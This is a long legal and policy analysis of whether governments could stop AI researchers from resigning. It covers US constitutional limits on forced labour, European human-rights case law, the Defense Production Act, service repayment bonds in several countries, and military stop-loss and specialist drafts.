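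*Robertson* seems the closest precedent, because the seamen had signed contracts and a deserting crew can endanger a ship. But the decision relied heavily on the history of seafaring, and AI research has no comparable tradition. Its other ground, that people cannot complain of a servitude they agreed to, is hard to reconcile with *Bailey*. The justices did leave a little room for other exceptions when they wrote that American law had punished breaches of service contracts only by soldiers, sailors "and possibly some others". The government could argue that people in charge of a dangerous AI system belong in that last group. That argument would best support a narrow offence of abandoning the system at a dangerous moment, and would give little support to a five-year term for someone whose work a colleague could take over.

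The road duty in *Butler* was very different from a five-year duty for a few hundred specialists. It was brief and fell on most men of working age, who could pay to avoid it. The draft cases rest on Congress's power to raise armies, and whether Congress could conscript specialists is a separate question about military status. Lower courts have upheld compulsory civilian work for conscientious objectors, as in *Heflin v. Sanford* (1944), but those men did it in place of military service. The government also could not rely on the Amendment's exception for punishing crime, because a legislature could then get around the Amendment by making it a crime to quit.

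The government would have its best argument in a major war. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may order civilians to stay in war work. President Franklin Roosevelt asked for a national service law in 1944, and in February 1945 the House passed a bill that would have let officials keep men aged 18 to 45 in essential jobs, with criminal penalties for those who left. The Senate rejected the final version in April, when the war in Europe was nearly over.

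Under these precedents, a peacetime ban on resigning would very probably fail. A wartime law requiring civilian service from the general population would have a better chance than one aimed at AI researchers, because it would be more like the duties the Court has accepted.

### Forced labour in European and international law

Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids slavery, servitude and forced or compulsory labour. Its definition of forced labour excludes, among other things, military service, civilian service by conscientious objectors in its place, service in an emergency or calamity that threatens the life or well-being of the community, and normal civic obligations. Governments can also suspend the ban on forced labour, though not on slavery and servitude, in a war or a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They may do so only as far as the situation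 strictly requires.

The European Court of Human Rights starts from the International Labour Organization's Convention 29 (1930), which defines forced labour as work that is exacted under threat of a penalty and that the worker did not volunteer to do. In *Van der Mussele v. Belgium* (1983), a trainee barrister complained that he had to defend poor clients without pay. The Court held that his choice of profession did not settle whether he had volunteered for this work, so it also considered whether the burden was disproportionate, and found that it was not. A researcher's signature on a five-year contract would therefore carry some weight but would not decide the case.

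An older decision about a dentist is closer to the case of a scarce specialist. Norway had few dentists in its far north, and a 1956 law allowed the government to send newly qualified ones there for up to two years. The government ordered one, Iversen, to serve for a year. He left after a few months, and a court fined him. In 1963 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Court, rejected his case by six votes to four. Four of the six thought that short, properly paid service of this kind was not forced labour, while the other two relied on the exception for emergencies.

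*Iversen* suggests that a European state could require some paid service from scarce professionals, but it is weak support for holding AI researchers in their jobs. The service was short, the law applied to a whole group of new graduates, and the vote was close. The Court has since taken a stricter view of obstacles to leaving, as in *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), which concerned the money an army doctor had to pay to leave early. The exception for emergencies might cover a few weeks of compulsory work after the theft of a dangerous model, but it would be difficult to extend to years of competition with a rival country.

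Convention 29 has similar exceptions, but its military one covers only work "of a purely military character". The ILO's committee of experts has long held that workers with open-ended contracts, including public servants, must be able to leave after reasonable notice. In its view, a law that stops them from leaving turns a voluntary job into compulsory service. Britain and China have ratified the convention. The United States has not, but it has ratified a 1957 convention against certain kinds of forced labour, including labour that a state mobilises for economic development.

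China nevertheless restricts resignation from some government posts in peacetime. Under its Civil Servants Law, an official may not resign from a special post involving state secrets, or before the post's secrecy period ends. Nor may officials resign while they have important unfinished work that they must complete themselves. An AI researcher who joined a Chinese ministry could thus face a restriction that American law almost certainly rules out. Researchers at private companies have more freedom on paper, since China's Labour Contract Law generally lets employees leave on 30 days' written notice.

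### What the Defense Production Act could do to a lab

In the United States, debate about compelling AI companies has centred on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act's main compulsory power lets the president require a company to accept a national defence contract and put it ahead of other work. According to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a business must accept such an order only if it normally sells the product or service and can meet the delivery terms. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

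A frontier lab that already sells access to its models would therefore struggle to refuse a priority order for that access. It is less clear that the government could order a new model without the usual safeguards, because the lab may never have sold one. This question arose in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. jhallard writes that it remained unclear how the Act could have applied. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so the courts had no order under the Act to consider. The Pentagon's demand concerned what the company would supply and did not extend to who worked there.

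The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president give priority to contracts "other than contracts of employment", so the priority power does not cover individual jobs. Without that exclusion, the president could apparently order a researcher to accept a government job and put it ahead of her work at the lab, because the president can direct orders to "any person" capable of performing them, and the Act's definition of a person includes individuals. That would turn a procurement power into a labour draft and raise constitutional problems.

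The next clause probably does not create a loophole. It allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and does not repeat the words about employment, so a government lawyer could argue that a researcher's work is a service. But that reading would let the president do through allocation exactly what Congress had excluded from the priority power, and courts generally avoid readings that raise serious constitutional doubts.

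A priority order could still affect the staff indirectly. The lab's managers could move people from a commercial product to the government's order and dismiss those who refused, but they could not use the order to stop anyone from resigning. If so many people left that the lab missed its delivery date, the company would have to explain the delay, but its former employees would have committed no offence under the Act.

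Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Presidents lost powers that included requisitioning property, setting wage ceilings and settling labour disputes. They cannot now use the Act to cap pay at frontier labs, because a surviving section rules out wage controls unless Congress specifically authorises them.

The remaining powers are more useful for funding and recruitment. The president can use purchases and other financial incentives to expand an industry, usually after a formal finding of need. Trump made such a finding for natural gas infrastructure in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can also set up a reserve of executives from private industry who train for government posts in an emergency. Membership is voluntary, and the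 reserve would suit a lab's managers better than most of its researchers because it covers executive posts.

Even these powers are temporary. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Congressional Record (2026) contains the text of a further extension to 11 December 2026, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place new orders under contracts that already have priority, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Trump has used the Act despite the short extensions, invoking it on 22 October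 to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

### What happens to staff when the state takes over

Redwood Research argues that a president would need Congress's authorisation to nationalise a lab, because the requisition power has expired. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, its best-known ruling on such seizures, the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so.

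If Congress did authorise a takeover, the effect on staff would depend on what the state acquired. When a government buys shares, the company remains the employer and its contracts continue. The US government's purchase of a 10% share in Intel did not make Intel's engineers federal employees. If the government bought a lab's computers and models instead, it would have to offer the staff new jobs. They could decline, and some might be ineligible. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress replaced private airport screeners with federal ones and required the new screeners to be US citizens, so experienced screeners who were not citizens lost their jobs. The same rule at a frontier lab would exclude much of the research staff.

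British law treats a sale of shares in much the same way but treats the sale of a business differently. Under the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006, employment contracts usually pass automatically to the new owner. An employee may object, and her contract then ends on the transfer. The law generally does not treat this as a dismissal, so she would get no redundancy pay. She could still claim that she was forced out if the transfer would substantially change her working conditions for the worse, for instance by moving her to a remote secure site.

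This right to object has an older basis in *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940). After a court order merged several mining companies, the new company claimed that a miner's contract had passed to it with the rest of the property. The House of Lords held that his contract could not pass without his consent. Lord Atkin wrote that the right to choose one's employer was the main difference between "a servant and a serf". A nationalisation statute could override the 2006 regulations, but a clause transferring staff would not stop them from giving notice.

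Researchers who became US federal employees would lose the right to strike. Striking against the government is a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison, and strikers can also lose their jobs. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had gone on strike, though each of them had been free to resign.

The difference between resigning and striking is less clear when many people resign at once. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. If federal employees made such a threat to win a concession and then go back to work, a court might call it a strike. The New Jersey Supreme Court reached that conclusion in 1968 about schoolteachers who had resigned together during a pay dispute. Researchers who meant to leave for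 good would have a much stronger defence.

Congress has protected individual resignations even while restricting strikes. A 1943 law made it a crime to organise a strike at a plant that the government had seized for the war, but exempted anyone who merely stopped working. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets courts suspend some strikes that threaten national health or safety, but bars them from forcing an individual to work without consent. So a government could seize a lab under a new law and break a strike there, but the usual American practice would leave each researcher free to resign.

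### Labour controls in the Second World War

During the Second World War, Britain directed civilians into jobs and restricted their leaving. In May 1940 Parliament allowed the government to place people's services at the disposal of the state. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, used regulations under that law to assign people to jobs, and from March 1941 he issued Essential Work Orders to keep them there. The United States relied mainly on controls over hiring. Its War Manpower Commission required many workers in essential industries to obtain a "statement of availability" before another employer could hire them.

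| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 and Defence Regulation 58A | Presidential orders of 1942 and 1943, resting partly on a 1942 law to stabilise wages and prices |
| Main rule | A worker needed official permission to leave | A worker could leave, but without a statement usually had to wait 60 days for a new job |
| Workers covered | About 8.5 million at the peak | About 27 million, by contemporary estimates, under the rules of April 1943 |
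| Maximum penalties | Three months in prison and a £100 fine in a magistrates' court; two years and £500 in a higher court | A year in prison and a $1,000 fine for wilful breaches of the 1943 rules |
| End | Lifted industry by industry after 1945; a weaker control on hiring lasted until 1950 | August 1945 |

Under a British Essential Work Order, the employer also needed permission to dismiss a worker, except for serious misconduct. Bevin applied the orders only to workplaces with acceptable pay and welfare arrangements, and workers received a guaranteed wage even when there was little for them to do. A worker who wanted to leave applied to a local official and could appeal to a board if the official refused. The orders did forbid workers to resign without permission, and those who left anyway could be prosecuted.

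Criminal penalties worked less well when many people resisted together. Under a separate ban on strikes, the government prosecuted about 1,000 miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent in January 1942 and jailed three of their leaders. The rest stayed on strike. The government soon released the three men, and most of the miners never paid their fines. Officials could hardly imprison the people they needed to dig coal, and a government would face the same difficulty with a small team of AI researchers.

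Under the American system, an employer had to give a worker a statement of availability if it dismissed her or laid her off for more than a short period. The public employment service could also issue one if the job did not make full use of her skills. Workers without a statement could quit at once, but most could not afford to stay idle for two months. Men also risked losing their draft deferment if they left an essential job. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether these pressures together amounted to involuntary servitude.

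The American model would be easier to defend today than a ban on resigning. Congress could forbid frontier labs to hire anyone from a state AI project until she had a release certificate or had waited a fixed period. A 60-day wait would do little to hold a researcher with millions in savings. A wait of several years would have more effect but would also take away much of the freedom to change employers that the Court defended in *Pollock*.

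British ministers could not easily revive Bevin's orders under existing emergency law. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and they cannot impose military service or prohibit strikes. The Act does not expressly mention forcing civilians to stay in their jobs. Lasting restrictions on resignation would almost certainly need a new Act of Parliament, which British courts could declare incompatible with Article 4 but could not strike down.

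## Can an employee be charged for leaving early?

A government usually cannot forbid a researcher to resign, but it can often make her pay for doing so, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Bailey*. A repayment bond sets out in advance what she would owe. She agrees in writing to serve for a set period in return for something of value, such as a degree course or a signing bonus, and to repay some or all of the money if she leaves early.

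An employee who breaks a bond by leaving early owes the government a civil debt. The government can sue her for it or deduct it from money it owes her, but it cannot prosecute her for leaving or force her to work off the debt, a practice known as peonage that Congress outlawed in 1867. She can leave whenever she thinks a new job is worth the price, so how well a bond keeps her depends on how large the debt is and who can pay it.

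### US federal service agreements

Federal agencies use several agreements of this kind. Some reduce the debt as the employee serves, while under others she can owe the full amount until the last day of the required service period.

| Agreement | What the government provides | Service in return | What she owes if she resigns early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tuition, travel, books and similar costs | At least three times the length of the training | Some or all of those costs, but not her salary |
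| Recruitment incentive | Usually up to 25% of basic pay for each year of service | Up to four years | Whatever she has received but not yet earned |
| Retention incentive | Usually up to 25% of basic pay | Set by the agreement | Normally nothing, because payment follows service |
| Student-loan repayment | Up to $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total | At least three years | Everything the agency has paid |
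| CyberAICorps scholarship | Tuition and a stipend, usually for up to three years | As long as the scholarship lasted | The scholarship, less credit for service |
| SMART scholarship | Tuition and a stipend | One year for each year of funding | The scholarship, less credit for service |

The training rule is in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, and each agency decides how long a course must be before the rule applies. An employee who takes a six-month course covered by the rule must promise at least eighteen months of service. If she resigns sooner, the agency can deduct the cost of the course from her final pay or her retirement credit, though it can waive the debt where collecting it would be unfair. It cannot charge her for moving to another federal agency unless it warns her before she starts there. OPM guidance excludes salary from the debt, so even a long course creates a fairly small one.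 A senior researcher from a frontier lab is unlikely to need expensive training.

Recruitment incentives are better suited to her. OPM's *payment and termination calculations* limits the total to 25% of annual basic pay for each year of service, up to four years. An agency with a critical need can get permission to pay 50% a year, but the U.S. Code still limits the total to one year's basic pay. The higher rate therefore lets the agency offer the same maximum for two years of service instead of four, which makes the job more attractive but holds her for less time.

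The U.S. Code lets an agency pay a retention incentive in instalments after completed periods of service, or as a lump sum at the end. An employee who leaves early therefore gives up the next payment but has nothing to return. The agency cannot make leaving more expensive by adding a retention incentive to a recruitment incentive, because the two cannot cover the same period.

Student-loan repayment has the harshest terms for an employee who leaves shortly before her agreement ends. If she left after two years and eleven months of a three-year agreement, she would still have to repay the full amount the agency had paid on her loans. But the sums are small, and many senior researchers have no student debt left.

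The two scholarships bind people before their careers begin. CyberAICorps, formerly CyberCorps, pays for study in cybersecurity and now AI, but leaves graduates to find a qualifying government job, normally within 18 months. If a graduate finds none, her scholarship can become a loan even if she was willing to serve. This became a practical problem in 2025, when the administration froze federal hiring and some agencies withdrew job offers. The National Science Foundation, which runs the scheme, can give graduates more time, or waive the obligation when meeting it is impossible or would cause extreme hardship.

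SMART, the Defense Department's scholarship for science and engineering students, reduces that risk by matching each student with a defence facility before the funding starts. If the facility later has no post for her, the department can try to place her at another. Governments that want bonds to produce AI staff would do well to copy this, because a student has good reason to turn down a scholarship if she fears that a hiring freeze will leave her with a large debt.

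### What a lab would have to pay

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an agency hires the researcher on basic pay of $200,000 and gives her the largest recruitment incentive, 25% a year for four years:

25% × $200,000 × 4 = $200,000

OPM guidance has allowed agencies to pay the whole sum on the first day. If an employee receives $200,000 this way and resigns after one year, having earned a quarter of it, she keeps $50,000 and owes $150,000.

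Her $150,000 debt is a minor hiring cost for a frontier lab that wants her back. It is 1.5% of a $10 million package of the kind Meta offered leading researchers. Most lab staff earn far less than that, but OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and the debt equals about five weeks' worth of such an award. The lab can add the money to her signing bonus. If tax took half, the lab would have to pay $300,000 to cover the debt, or 3% of the $10 million package. Section 209's ban on outside pay for government work would not prevent this payment once she had left government.

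The debt could also be much smaller than $150,000. Federal law limits most employees' total pay in a calendar year to about $250,000 and postpones the rest. If she started in January, the agency could pay her only about $50,000 of the incentive in her first year, roughly the part she would have earned by December. She could then leave owing almost nothing. Someone who started in October would draw much less salary that year, so the agency could pay her most or all of the incentive before January.

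These bonds recover only money the government has already paid, so an agency cannot solve this by writing a larger figure into the agreement. For her to owe $3 million, the agency would first have to give her at least that much. If it could afford that, it could pay her a competitive salary instead and would have less need for a bond.

### Longer bonds in France and Singapore

France and Singapore ask for more years of service, mostly from people the state has educated since they were about 18 or 20.

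French students who win places at the *écoles normales supérieures* through the main national examination become trainee civil servants. The state pays them for up to four years, and they promise ten years of public service, counted from the day they enter. Four years' pay at about €1,400 a month after deductions comes to roughly €67,000. Someone who leaves for industry early must repay a share of that proportional to the time remaining, which would be about €27,000 after six of the ten years. Graduates of the national school for senior administrators make a similar ten-year commitment.

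The École polytechnique, a military engineering school that trains many of France's senior technical officials, has its own version of the repayment, known as the *pantoufle* ("slipper"). The French verb for moving from government to business is *pantoufler*. Companies that recruit engineers from state service have long paid the *pantoufle* for them, and a frontier lab that paid off a researcher's bond would be doing the same.

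Singapore's bonds cost more to break. Its Public Service Commission generally asks for four years of service after a degree at home, five after study in a non-English-speaking country and six after study in an English-speaking one. A scholar who leaves early must usually repay the cost of the unserved part with compound interest, typically at 10% a year. If the government spent S$100,000 at the start of each year of a four-year degree, a graduate who refused to serve at all would owe about S$510,000 with interest on the day she finished, or very roughly US$400,000. Singapore also asks scholars to provide guarantors, often their parents, who become liable if the scholar does not pay.

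That debt would frighten a new graduate, and the risk to her parents may deter her more than the sum itself. But a lab that could pay her $1.5 million a year could settle it with about three months of her pay. Singapore's model is most useful to a government that wants to train its own researchers and can wait years for them, and is of little use to one that needs people who already work at the frontier.

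### When the price becomes compulsion

Greek law required army officers to serve for three times the length of their training, up to 25 years, and gave them no right to buy their way out. In 2000 the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) complained about the law to the European Committee of Social Rights, an expert body that monitors compliance with the European Social Charter, a treaty on labour and social rights.

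The European Committee of Social Rights upheld the complaint in *FIDH v. Greece*. It later summarised its reasoning in *European Organisation of Military Associations and Trade Unions (EUROMIL) v. Ireland* (2021). It had found a 25-year term excessive, and held that too long a term can violate the freedom to leave an occupation even when the person joined voluntarily. The law did not let people pay to leave early, so the Committee had no fee to assess and judged only the length of the term.

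According to EUROFEDOP's *Réclamation Collective contre Grèce* (2015), a later complaint by a European federation of public-service unions, doctors owed 18 years of service for six years of medical school and five more for specialist training. A voluntary course of two or three years could add another six to nine, bringing the total to between 29 and 32 years, but the obligation was capped at 25. A doctor who entered the academy at 18 could therefore be 49 before she was free to leave.

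In 2004, Greece changed the law to reduce the basic term to twice the length of an officer's studies and let officers leave early for a fee. The fee was the basic monthly wage for their rank multiplied by the number of months they had left to serve. It led to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Chitos v. Greece* (2015). The army had paid Georgios Chitos a salary while he studied medicine free of charge and then trained for five more years as an anaesthetist. He resigned in January 2006, aged 37.

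The army told him to serve another nine years and four months or pay €106,960, about €950 for each remaining month. He appealed to the Greek Court of Audit, which eventually held that the army should have counted his specialist training as service. The court cut the remaining term to four years and four months and the fee to €49,978.

He then won in Strasbourg, but on narrow grounds. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention's exception for military service covers conscripts, not professional officers like him. But it accepted that a state's need to recover training costs and keep enough staff can justify barring officers from resigning for a certain time and charging them for leaving early. Chitos had received about €87,000 to €91,000 in pay during his studies and specialist training. The final fee was less than two-thirds of that, and the Court did not consider it unreasonable.

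The Court condemned the way Greece collected the money. A Greek judge had suspended payment while Chitos appealed, but the tax office demanded the original sum anyway and added more than €13,000 in interest. The army also did not mention in its decision that he could pay in instalments. He paid €112,156 in May 2010 to avoid most of the interest, and waited almost four years for the state to refund €59,750. The Court ruled unanimously that Greece had placed a disproportionate burden on him and awarded him €5,000 for non-financial harm.

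Later decisions suggest that moderate terms will usually survive. In 2017 the European Committee of Social Rights found by 13 votes to one that Greece's revised rules for military doctors complied with the Charter, according to the Council of Europe's *No. 115/2015 European Federation of Employees in Public Services (EUROFEDOP) v. Greece*. In the Irish case, enlisted soldiers could buy their way out for between €50 and €6,345, depending on their training and service, but might have to wait up to 90 days. The Committee repeated that exit fees must be proportionate and found these reasonable. It called 90 days "rather long" but accepted it.

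A European government could use this reasoning to reclaim the unearned part of a signing bonus, or the cost of a doctorate it paid for. It would find it harder to charge a researcher for skills she learned at a lab. In *Chitos*, the Court measured the fee against what the state had given the applicant and the advantages he had over civilian students. A fee based on a researcher's worth to a competitor would have no such justification, even if the government badly needed her.

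### Penalties and private training debts

Contract law sets a separate limit, because English and American courts will not enforce a penalty, meaning a sum meant to punish someone for breaking a contract. In England, the UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) that a sum due on breach is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. American courts ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss.

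A clause that makes a researcher return the unearned part of a bonus should pass either test. In *Strathclyde Regional Council v Neil* (1984), a Scottish court enforced a similar agreement against a social worker who had left before completing the service she had promised in return for a training course. A fixed charge of $1 million for someone who had received a $200,000 bonus would be much harder to defend. An English employer might argue that keeping a dangerous project staffed was a legitimate interest worth more than the bonus. The employer might also draft the charge as a price for leaving early, which the penalty rule does not cover if leaving is not a breach of contract.

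The US Congress has more freedom than an ordinary employer, because it can write the terms into a statute. It did so for the National Health Service Corps, which funds medical students who agree to work in places short of doctors. A scholar who breaks the agreement owes:

3 × F × (t − s) / t

Here F is the money the government paid plus interest, t is the number of months of service she owed, and s is the number she served. Federal appeals courts have upheld this triple charge. They have treated the obligation as statutory, so the ordinary rule against penalties did not bar the charge. They have also noted that replacing a doctor may cost the government more than her scholarship.

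If Congress applied the same formula to the $200,000 incentive in the earlier example, the researcher who left after one of her four years would owe $450,000 instead of $150,000, ignoring interest. A leading lab could still afford that. A higher multiplier might deter the lab, but it would also deter the researcher from signing, and courts might ask whether the charge was a way of forcing her to stay.

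Private employers face stricter limits, which matter if the government uses contractors. There is no general federal ban on making workers repay training costs, but courts have applied the forced-labour offence that Congress created in 2000 to charges for leaving. In *Paguirigan v. Prompt Nursing Employment Agency* (2019), a federal court in New York considered contracts that charged nurses from the Philippines up to $25,000 for leaving before their terms ended. It held that the charge was an unenforceable penalty and that the employers had used it to obtain forced labour.

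States have begun to go further. Since the start of 2026, California has barred most new agreements that make workers pay when they leave a job. An employer can still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but only if the repayment period lasts no more than two years, the debt falls in proportion to the time served and carries no interest, and the worker could have chosen to receive the bonus at the end of that period instead. The law also makes exceptions for some training that leads to a transferable qualification. New York passed a broadly similar law in December 2025, then narrowed it and delayed its start.

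A California lab can therefore use a signing bonus to hold a researcher for up to two years, while a federal agency can do so for up to four. State law generally cannot control the terms of federal employment, but it does apply to contractors. A company running a government AI project in California could not avoid the two-year limit just because the work was for a federal agency.

How far a debt compels a worker also depends on her wealth. The test under the forced-labour law is whether the threatened harm would make a reasonable person in the worker's circumstances stay. A $25,000 charge could make a newly arrived nurse stay. It would be hard to argue that a $150,000 charge compelled a researcher with $2 million in shares and a lab offering to pay it. A junior government engineer earning $130,000, with no shares and no such offer, would have a much stronger claim. If an agency gave both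 the same bond, it would probably keep the engineer and lose the researcher.

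## Can military status be used to keep technical staff?

A government has far more power over staff in uniform than over civilians. A civilian researcher who leaves a federal laboratory may owe money, but a soldier who leaves without permission commits the crime of absence without leave under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. A soldier who leaves intending never to return is guilty of desertion, which in wartime carries a maximum penalty of death, although the United States last executed a deserter in 1945.

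An officer's resignation of her commission has no effect until her service accepts it. If she submits it and leaves for good before she hears back, that is also desertion under the code. So if the researcher from the earlier example became an Army officer, she could not take up her old lab's offer until the Army agreed to release her.

Officers who stay but refuse to work can also go to prison. Howard Levy, a dermatologist serving as an Army captain during the Vietnam War, refused to train Special Forces medics and told Black soldiers that they should refuse to fight. A court-martial sentenced him to three years' hard labour. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the armed forces need stricter discipline than civilian society. A researcher in uniform who refused to train a model because she thought it unsafe would also risk prison, unless the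 order was unlawful.

European governments have somewhat less freedom to hold volunteers. In 1968 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected complaints from four young Britons who had joined the forces at 15 or 16 and owed nine years' service from the age of 18. It thought the Convention's exception for military service covered volunteers as well as conscripts. The European Court of Human Rights abandoned that view in *Chitos*, so a European army would now have to show that a long term of service for a professional officer was proportionate.

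### Service terms and recall

| US power | Whom it affects | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial service obligation | Everyone who joins for the first time | Usually eight years, part of it in the reserve |
| Flight-training obligation | Air Force pilots | Ten years after training |
| Recall in an emergency declared by the president | Up to a million reservists at a time | 24 months |
| Recall in a war or emergency declared by Congress | Any reservist | The war or emergency plus six months |
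| Stop-loss: keeping people in uniform after their agreed term has ended | Members the president considers essential | No fixed period, but only during certain call-ups of reservists |

Military pilots show how a long service obligation works for technical staff who are expensive to train. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that training one fighter pilot cost between $5.6 million and $10.9 million, depending on the aircraft. Federal law sets a minimum obligation of eight years for pilots of jet aircraft, and the Air Force requires ten, counted from the end of flight training. Someone who becomes an officer at 22 and qualifies as a pilot at 24 therefore has no right to leave until she is 34. After that, the Air Force has to compete with airlines for her, and it has offered experienced pilots up to $50,000 a year to stay longer.

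These obligations can be longer than people expect. In 2023 the Army told more than 600 aviators that they owed three extra years of service. They had accepted the extra years in return for their choice of branch, and many believed they were already serving them. The Army admitted that it had tracked the obligation poorly, but it still insisted that they serve the time.

The Air Force can ask pilots for ten years of service because they commit before they learn to fly, and few could afford the training otherwise. A researcher at a frontier AI lab is already trained. The Army could offer her a commission with the ordinary eight-year obligation and ask her to spend several of those years on active duty. But she would have little reason to accept, because civilian agencies offer similar work that she can leave at any time.

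Federal law also makes it easier for her to return to industry afterwards. An employer must generally re-employ someone who leaves for up to five years of military service, and must count the absence towards benefits that depend on seniority. She could argue that these include shares that vest with length of service. A civilian who resigns from a lab to join an agency does not have these rights.

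A soldier who leaves active duty before completing an eight-year service obligation usually passes into the Individual Ready Reserve, whose members don't train or draw regular pay but can be recalled by the government. A government could use this arrangement to let researchers work at frontier labs, keep their knowledge current, and return in a crisis. Some would probably not report, judging by the Army's experience in 2004, when it ordered about 5,600 members of the reserve back to duty, mostly for Iraq and Afghanistan. More than 700 of the roughly 2,500 who were due to report by early November had not appeared.

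### Stop-loss after 2001

Section 12305 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the president to suspend laws on promotion, retirement and separation for any service member he considers essential to national security. He can do so only while reservists are on active duty under one of the main call-up powers. President George H. W. Bush first used this power, known as stop-loss, for the Gulf War in 1990, and the armed forces used it again after the attacks of September 2001.

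In April 2005 stop-loss affected about 14,000 soldiers, according to The Seattle Times' *Pentagon's "stop-loss" policy on trial here* (2005). The total over the years was much larger, because soldiers left stop-loss as their units came home and others took their place. Congress later gave people $500 for each month the services had held them under stop-loss between September 2001 and September 2009. Official estimates of how many qualified ranged from about 145,000 to 185,000.

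Emiliano Santiago, a sergeant in the Oregon National Guard, brought the best-known challenge. His eight-year enlistment was due to end on 27 June 2004. According to the opinion in *Santiago v. Rumsfeld*, the Army extended it shortly before that date, when it alerted his unit for active service. The Army later moved his leaving date to 24 December 2031. The government said the new date was an administrative convenience and did not claim to need him for another 27 years.

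Santiago argued that the Army had broken his contract, exceeded its statutory power and denied him due process. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all three arguments in May 2005. JURIST's *Ruling on stop-loss extensions of military service* (2005) quotes the judges' acknowledgment of the "disruption, hardship and risk" he faced. But his enlistment papers had stated that the government could extend his service.

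The soldier in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2006) had an agreement that looked much more like a short trial. He had joined the California National Guard in 2003 under a one-year scheme for veterans that recruiters called "Try One", and then signed up for a second year. In July 2004 the Army activated his unit for the Iraq war and told him to serve until March 2006, about eleven months beyond his term. The full opinion, in FindLaw's *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, explains why he lost:

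- The name of the scheme could not override the document he had signed, which allowed for an extension.
- The president did not have to decide that this particular soldier was essential, or give reasons.
- The court would not review the military's decision to activate his unit.

A researcher in the military would therefore fail if she argued that her project could manage without her. She might do better to argue that the government had not met the statute's conditions, for example because no qualifying call-up of reservists was under way. Courts have also been reluctant to release soldiers while a case is pending. In February 2005 a judge in Washington refused to release David Qualls, another soldier held past his term, partly because his release could disrupt the military, as JURIST's *Judge refuses to release ‘stop loss’ soldier from Army duty* (2005) reported.

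The Pentagon eventually gave up routine use of stop-loss, its power to keep service members past the end of their contracts, even though courts kept upholding it. In March 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that holding so many people felt like breaking faith with them, and the Army released the last soldiers held under the policy in 2011.

### Drafting doctors and other specialists

Stop-loss applies only to people already in the military. A government needs a draft to put unwilling civilians in uniform, and Congress has created one for a single group of professions before. In September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, it authorised a special draft of doctors, dentists and related specialists up to the age of 50. The draft started with those who had studied at government expense, or had avoided service in the Second World War to study, and had served little since. Most doctors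 who faced the draft volunteered for a commission, because otherwise they could have entered as privates.

In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), a doctor who had entered the Army under this law asked the courts to release him. Orloff had declined to tell the Army whether he had belonged to organisations that the government considered subversive. The Army kept him in the enlisted ranks and at first gave him work below his qualifications. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government had conceded that it must use drafted doctors within their profession, and had moved him to medical duties.

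The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had no right to more than that. The president could refuse him a commission, and the justices would not examine which medical tasks he performed. "Judges are not given the task of running the Army," Justice Jackson wrote. If Congress drafted AI researchers for their skills, they could probably insist on technical work, but they could not expect a court to choose their project.

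The doctor draft ended with the general draft in 1973, but a plan to revive it still exists. In 1987 Congress told the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, to prepare for calling up health workers. The resulting plan covers men and women aged 20 to 45 in more than 60 health professions. Congress would have to pass a law before the agency could use it.

Selective Service considered a draft of computer specialists and linguists in the early 2000s. In a February 2003 paper for Pentagon officials, it suggested registering women as well as men, raising the upper age from 25 to 34, and requiring people to report any skills they had from a government list. The agency's spokesman said in 2004 that a draft of people with special skills was more likely than a general one. The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal. A national commission that reviewed the draft in 2020 recommended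 voluntary ways of finding people with critical skills.

### What a draft of AI researchers would need

Congress would have to authorise a draft, because the president's authority to draft people expired in July 1973. Selective Service plans to deliver its first draftees 193 days after authorisation, which is no faster than expedited civilian hiring.

The existing register would not help much. It covers only men aged 18 to 25 and does not record their occupations. Many researchers with a doctorate and a few years at a lab are too old to be on it. Congress could raise the age limit, as it did for doctors. The Supreme Court upheld male-only registration in *Rostker v. Goldberg* (1981), but Congress could choose to include women.

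Defining the group would be harder than it was for doctors in 1950. The government could identify doctors by their licences, but AI researchers have no licence, and people with the same job title do very different work. Congress could instead draft the technical staff of named companies, although they could avoid this by resigning before the law took effect.

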